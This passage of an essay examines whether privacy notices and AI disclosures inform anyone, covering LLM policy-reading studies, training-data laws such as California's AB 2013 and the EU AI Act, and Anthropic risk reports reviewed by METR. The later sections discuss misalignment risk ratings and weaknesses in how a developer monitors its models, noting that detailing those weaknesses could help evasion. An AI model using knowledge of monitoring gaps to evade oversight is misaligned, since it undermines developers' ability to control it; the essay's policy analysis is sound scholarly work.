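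Pałka and colleagues wrote a mock policy of this kind and tested language models on nine questions a consumer might ask. *Evaluating LLMs Towards Automated Assessment of Privacy Policy Understandability*, by Mori, Ito and colleagues, cites this work as showing that GPT-4 understood such a policy with high precision. The test was favourable to the model, since the policy's writers wanted the model to understand it.

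Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025), in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management Through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, randomly assigned 100 people either to read a privacy policy themselves or to use an assistant that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Those with the assistant averaged 2.6 out of 3 on a comprehension test, against 1.8 for the readers, and took 5.5 minutes instead of 15.8. The difference in scores is large, but the test had only three multiple-choice questions, two of which offered "all of the above" as an answer. The researchers also recruited participants through social platforms and personal networks. The time saving is less certain than the scores, because the published test statistic for time is about half of what the paper's averages and standard deviations imply.

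Mori and colleagues compared how well models and people answered questions about a privacy policy. They wrote a Japanese policy for an imaginary step-counting app, then made four worse versions of it, each with different faults. Each of 449 people answered seven questions about one version, and three leading models of mid-2024 answered the questions about all five. The paper reports that the models answered 85.2 percent correctly and the people 63.0 percent, but 85.2 percent is the score of the best model, GPT-4o. The three models together averaged about 80 percent.

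| Main fault in the policy | GPT-4o | Average of three models | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 72.1% |
| Poor writing | 100% | 100% | 74.0% |
| Technical or vague terms | 69% | 56% | 50.5% |
| Scattered information | 86% | 81% | 59.2% |
| Missing information | 71% | 62% | 59.0% |

The models handled double negatives and overlong sentences perfectly, so they can remove much of the difficulty caused by bad prose. Both models and people had trouble when information was scattered or missing. One version mentioned the company's use of email addresses for advertising away from the main list of uses. Two of the three models missed it every time, and only 15 percent of people answered that question correctly. Another version listed the data and the purposes separately without matching them, so nobody could tell which data served which purpose. None of the models ever identified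 this problem, and only 6.5 percent of people did. GPT-4o and Claude, Anthropic's model, answered as if the company used all the data for all the purposes.

Some of the models' errors are debatable. When a policy mentioned only "the basic functions of the service", the models' usual answer was that the policy did not specify the use in question. The researchers marked this wrong because they had decided that the phrase included counting steps, but a careful lawyer might disagree.

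Newer models would probably find more of the scattered details, but they can't recover a fact the company left out or give a precise meaning to a phrase its lawyers kept vague. At best they can point out the gap. Pałka and colleagues therefore need the law to make companies write complete and precise notices, and regulators to check those notices against what the companies do. A website owner who doesn't know where an advertising network sends the data could not comply with such a law.

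People also have to judge how far to trust an LLM that reads policies for them. Participants in the study by Sun and colleagues rated their trust in the information at 4.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.8 without it. Yet the researchers warn that the model sometimes made up answers. When they had it sort passages from real policies by topic, it recognised only 16 percent of those about how long companies keep data. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, found that people using their own LLM reader tended to ask for evidence. A quotation from the policy lets them catch an invented answer, but not a passage the model overlooked.

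Understanding a notice is also only part of protecting one's privacy. If Cofone is right that people disclose mainly because they can't judge the risk, a good LLM reader should change what some of them do. Sun and colleagues found that participants felt more confident about managing their privacy after using the assistant, but did not record whether anyone changed a setting or refused a service. And when the terms are take it or leave it, people who learn exactly which companies will receive their data still have only those two options.

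## Can disclosures about AI systems inform anyone?

AI companies publish several kinds of document about their systems. A chatbot's privacy policy explains what the company does with users' conversations, and it is the only one of these documents that companies ask readers to agree to. A training-data disclosure describes the data that went into a model, and both California and the European Union now require one. Some developers also publish long reports on the dangers of their most capable models.

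The transparency paradox is an argument about consent. If users can't understand a policy, clicking "accept" means little. A risk report for regulators and researchers, however, can succeed even if no ordinary user reads it. Nissenbaum's argument therefore applies almost unchanged to chatbot policies, but to the other documents only where the public is supposed to make choices based on them.

AI makes it harder to describe accurately how people's data will be used. The website owner in Nissenbaum's example didn't know where an advertising network sent people's data, but somebody at the network did. When a developer trains a model on people's data, nobody can list everything the model will later produce from that data. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) calls this the scope problem and gives the example of a voice actor who makes recordings for an audiobook system. The finished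 model could also imitate the actor's voice endorsing a politician or giving financial advice.

But the actor doesn't need to foresee every such sentence, because a contract can permit audiobooks and forbid everything else. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with voice companies that give its members some say over how their voices are used. People whose web pages a developer has scraped are worse off, because nobody told them or asked their permission.

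Consent to AI training is also hard to take back. Training leaves traces of people's data in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and developers have no easy way to remove one person's traces. Pistilli and Trevelin write that even retraining may leave some influence behind. That seems right if the new model starts from the old one or learns from its output, but a model trained from scratch without the data would have no such traces. Few developers would pay for that to meet a single request. And a company that adapts someone else's model often has no access to the original data, so it can't ask the people concerned for consent again.

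### What chatbot users are told

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of LLM companies' privacy policies, dating from 2021 to mid-2025. Help Net Security reported the study's 3,346-word average as covering 11 providers, but it covers nine. For Google and Meta, the researchers examined only the AI documents and left out the general policies, which deal mostly with other products.

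The average LLM policy takes 13 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. It is 54 percent longer than the 2019 average of 2,178 words for general software, but this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because popular services have longer policies than obscure ones. Tao and colleagues cite an average of 3,200 words for popular software in 2018, and the LLM policies are only 5 percent longer.

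The policies are also hard to read. The median policy in 2025 had a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 15.7, compared with 13.2 for general software in 2019. The formula converts the length of sentences and words into a year of American schooling, and 15.7 is close to the final year of university. The formula doesn't account for vague terms or scattered information, which lowered people's scores in the Japanese experiment more than clumsy sentences did.

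LLM privacy policies are vague, and the information is scattered across documents. In 2025, 75 percent of the policies' sentences contained at least one word from a standard list of vague terms. This is only slightly above the 72 percent for general software in 2021, and longer sentences are more likely to contain such a word. Individual passages are better evidence of vagueness. The French company Mistral once wrote that it used "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, and later changed this to "good practices". xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, promises reasonable efforts to correct false personal information in its models' answers but warns that this may not be feasible. Anthropic spread its privacy information across a policy and 24 help articles.

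Tao and colleagues suggest that the disclosures are vague because models behave unpredictably, laws differ between countries, and companies release new features so quickly that a precise statement may soon be false. A study of documents can't show which of these reasons influenced the lawyers who wrote them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added LLM tools that answer questions about their privacy documents, but these tools can't make a vague promise precise.

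Few users seem to exercise the choices the policies offer. In a survey of 211 chatbot users that Tao and colleagues cite, only 7 percent had opted out of letting companies train models on their data. Many misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would do. Defaults and present bias could partly explain why so few opted out, so the figure doesn't show how many people would object if asked directly.

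### What was in the training data?

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. They must describe the sources, the approximate number of data points, how they processed the data and whether they used synthetic data. They must also state whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they bought or licensed the data.

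The EU AI Act requires a similar public summary for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

| | AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of generative AI | Developers of general-purpose models |
| Format | The developer's choice | A template from the European Commission |
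| Enforcement | No agency named; the state attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law | The Commission, which has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Can people check for their own data? | No | No |

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws like these can fail in three ways. The required disclosures may not serve the law's aim (the specification gap), companies may not disclose truthfully or at all (the enforcement gap), and even truthful disclosures may change nothing (the impact gap).

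Personal data illustrate the specification gap. Suppose a woman has kept a blog about her illness and wants to know whether Google trained a model on it. In its statement under AB 2013, which covers all its generative AI services from search to YouTube, Google acknowledges that some of the datasets include personal information. This would be true whether the data described one person or a billion, so she still can't tell whether Google used her blog.

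To answer her question, Google would have to offer what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which would let her submit the blog's address or text and get a yes or no. They write that no current policy requires this. The GDPR comes closer than they acknowledge, since it lets people ask an organisation whether it is processing data about them, but a developer that has scraped billions of pages may be unable to find one person's data in them.

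She can't find out whether her blog was in the training data by questioning the model either. A model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it, so she can't conclude that the blog was left out just because the model doesn't repeat it. A model can also produce a passage word for word that wasn't in its training data, by piecing it together from similar material. Even if she had a right to ask the company whether her blog was included, she would have to trust a "no" unless somebody else could inspect the data. A tool for searching the data would create another privacy problem, because strangers could use it to look her up.

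The wording of AB 2013 was a compromise. A California legislative committee argued that people can't make informed purchases without knowing what data went into AI products. Industry groups objected that detailed disclosures would reveal trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give general ranges instead of exact numbers of data points.

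Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as an example to follow. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Laboratories can measure the vitamins in food, but no equivalent test of a finished AI model can show whether a developer has described its training data accurately.

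AB 2013 also gives developers a reason to disclose as little as possible. A frank account of the copyrighted or personal material they used could help people sue them under copyright or privacy law, where developers could lose far more than a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations, but private plaintiffs can't collect penalties. They must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing that a company used their work. European fines are large enough to weaken the incentive to disclose little, though the Commission will still find it hard to check whether a summary is true.

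The impact gap would remain even if every summary were accurate. Developers train most large models on as much of the internet as they can collect, so a customer who objects may find no competitor that does otherwise. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After American law required food makers to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company was less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer can similarly protect itself by stating that its data "may include" copyrighted material.

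In the first responses to AB 2013, OpenAI and Google posted brief, general statements, while Anthropic tried to address every item on the law's list. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect anyone's data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets to competitors without making clear how consumers would benefit. xAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but its point about consumers is close to what Shen and colleagues conclude about the specification gap.

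### Experts and withheld evidence

Shen and colleagues recommend that data disclosures serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. Reports on the risks of AI already have readers of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, picked out two points that a casual reader could easily miss. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", and had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

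Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They used the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

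An equally expert reader of the public report would probably have overestimated how good the monitoring was, and so would an LLM. Expertise helps people understand what a company discloses, but it doesn't tell them what the company left out. Even the METR reviewers had no evidence beyond the company's own internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

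Anthropic withheld much more in a second METR project, which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The published sentence agreed with the central estimate but left out the company's uncertainty about whether the speed-up exceeded two, a threshold it had chosen to mention.

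METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This obstacle differs from the one Nissenbaum described. A complete list of advertising servers is useless to most readers but harmless to them, whereas full disclosure of AI research methods could speed up a race that many people want to slow down. A full account of weaknesses in monitoring could help someone evade it.

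Outside reviewers can partly solve this problem by reading the evidence in private and publishing their judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's contract with Anthropic let it reveal whether the company had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The public then knows that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters, but has to take METR's word for the rest. The surgical patients in Nissenbaum's example also rely on other people's checks, but those checks don't depend on the surgeon's permission, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

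### Notice without consent

The philosopher Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, accepts that privacy notices can't support meaningful consent but argues that they are still worth having. People need to understand a great deal to consent, because consenting usually waives some of their rights, but they can use a notice in other ways without understanding as much. For example, someone who knows only that an app shares data with third parties can withhold sensitive details or ask an expert to investigate.

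Susser's best example for AI is automated decisions about welfare benefits. People can't properly challenge such a decision if they don't know a computer system made it. One sentence can tell them, and they don't need to understand the software to appeal. A disclosure like this avoids the transparency paradox because it gives people a simple fact when they can act on it.

Notices can also help people who never read them. Campaign groups can use freedom of information laws to get documents from government agencies, but they have few comparable ways to learn what private companies do. Mandatory disclosure gives them something to check. Writing a notice can also lead a company to change its practices. When a 1999 American law made financial institutions send customers annual privacy notices, many had to find out for the first time how they shared data. The law professor Peter Swire found that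 many discovered practices they then decided to change.

These benefits depend on how much a company has to disclose. A bank can't describe its data sharing accurately without investigating it, but a developer can write that some of its datasets include personal information without opening any of them. A statement that vague gives campaigners nothing to check and regulators no definite promise to enforce. Susser also warns that some people take the mere existence of a privacy policy as a sign that their data are safe. A long risk report could reassure people in the same way.

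Susser's proposal therefore relies on rules that forbid the worst practices whether or not companies disclose them. For AI, it also needs someone who can see the evidence and press the company to respond. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. METR could only publish its criticism, but a regulator can stop a service, as Italy's data protection authority did in 2023 when it temporarily banned ChatGPT over alleged violations of the GDPR. Tao and colleagues record that OpenAI then disclosed more about how it used people's data for training and gave users more control over it.
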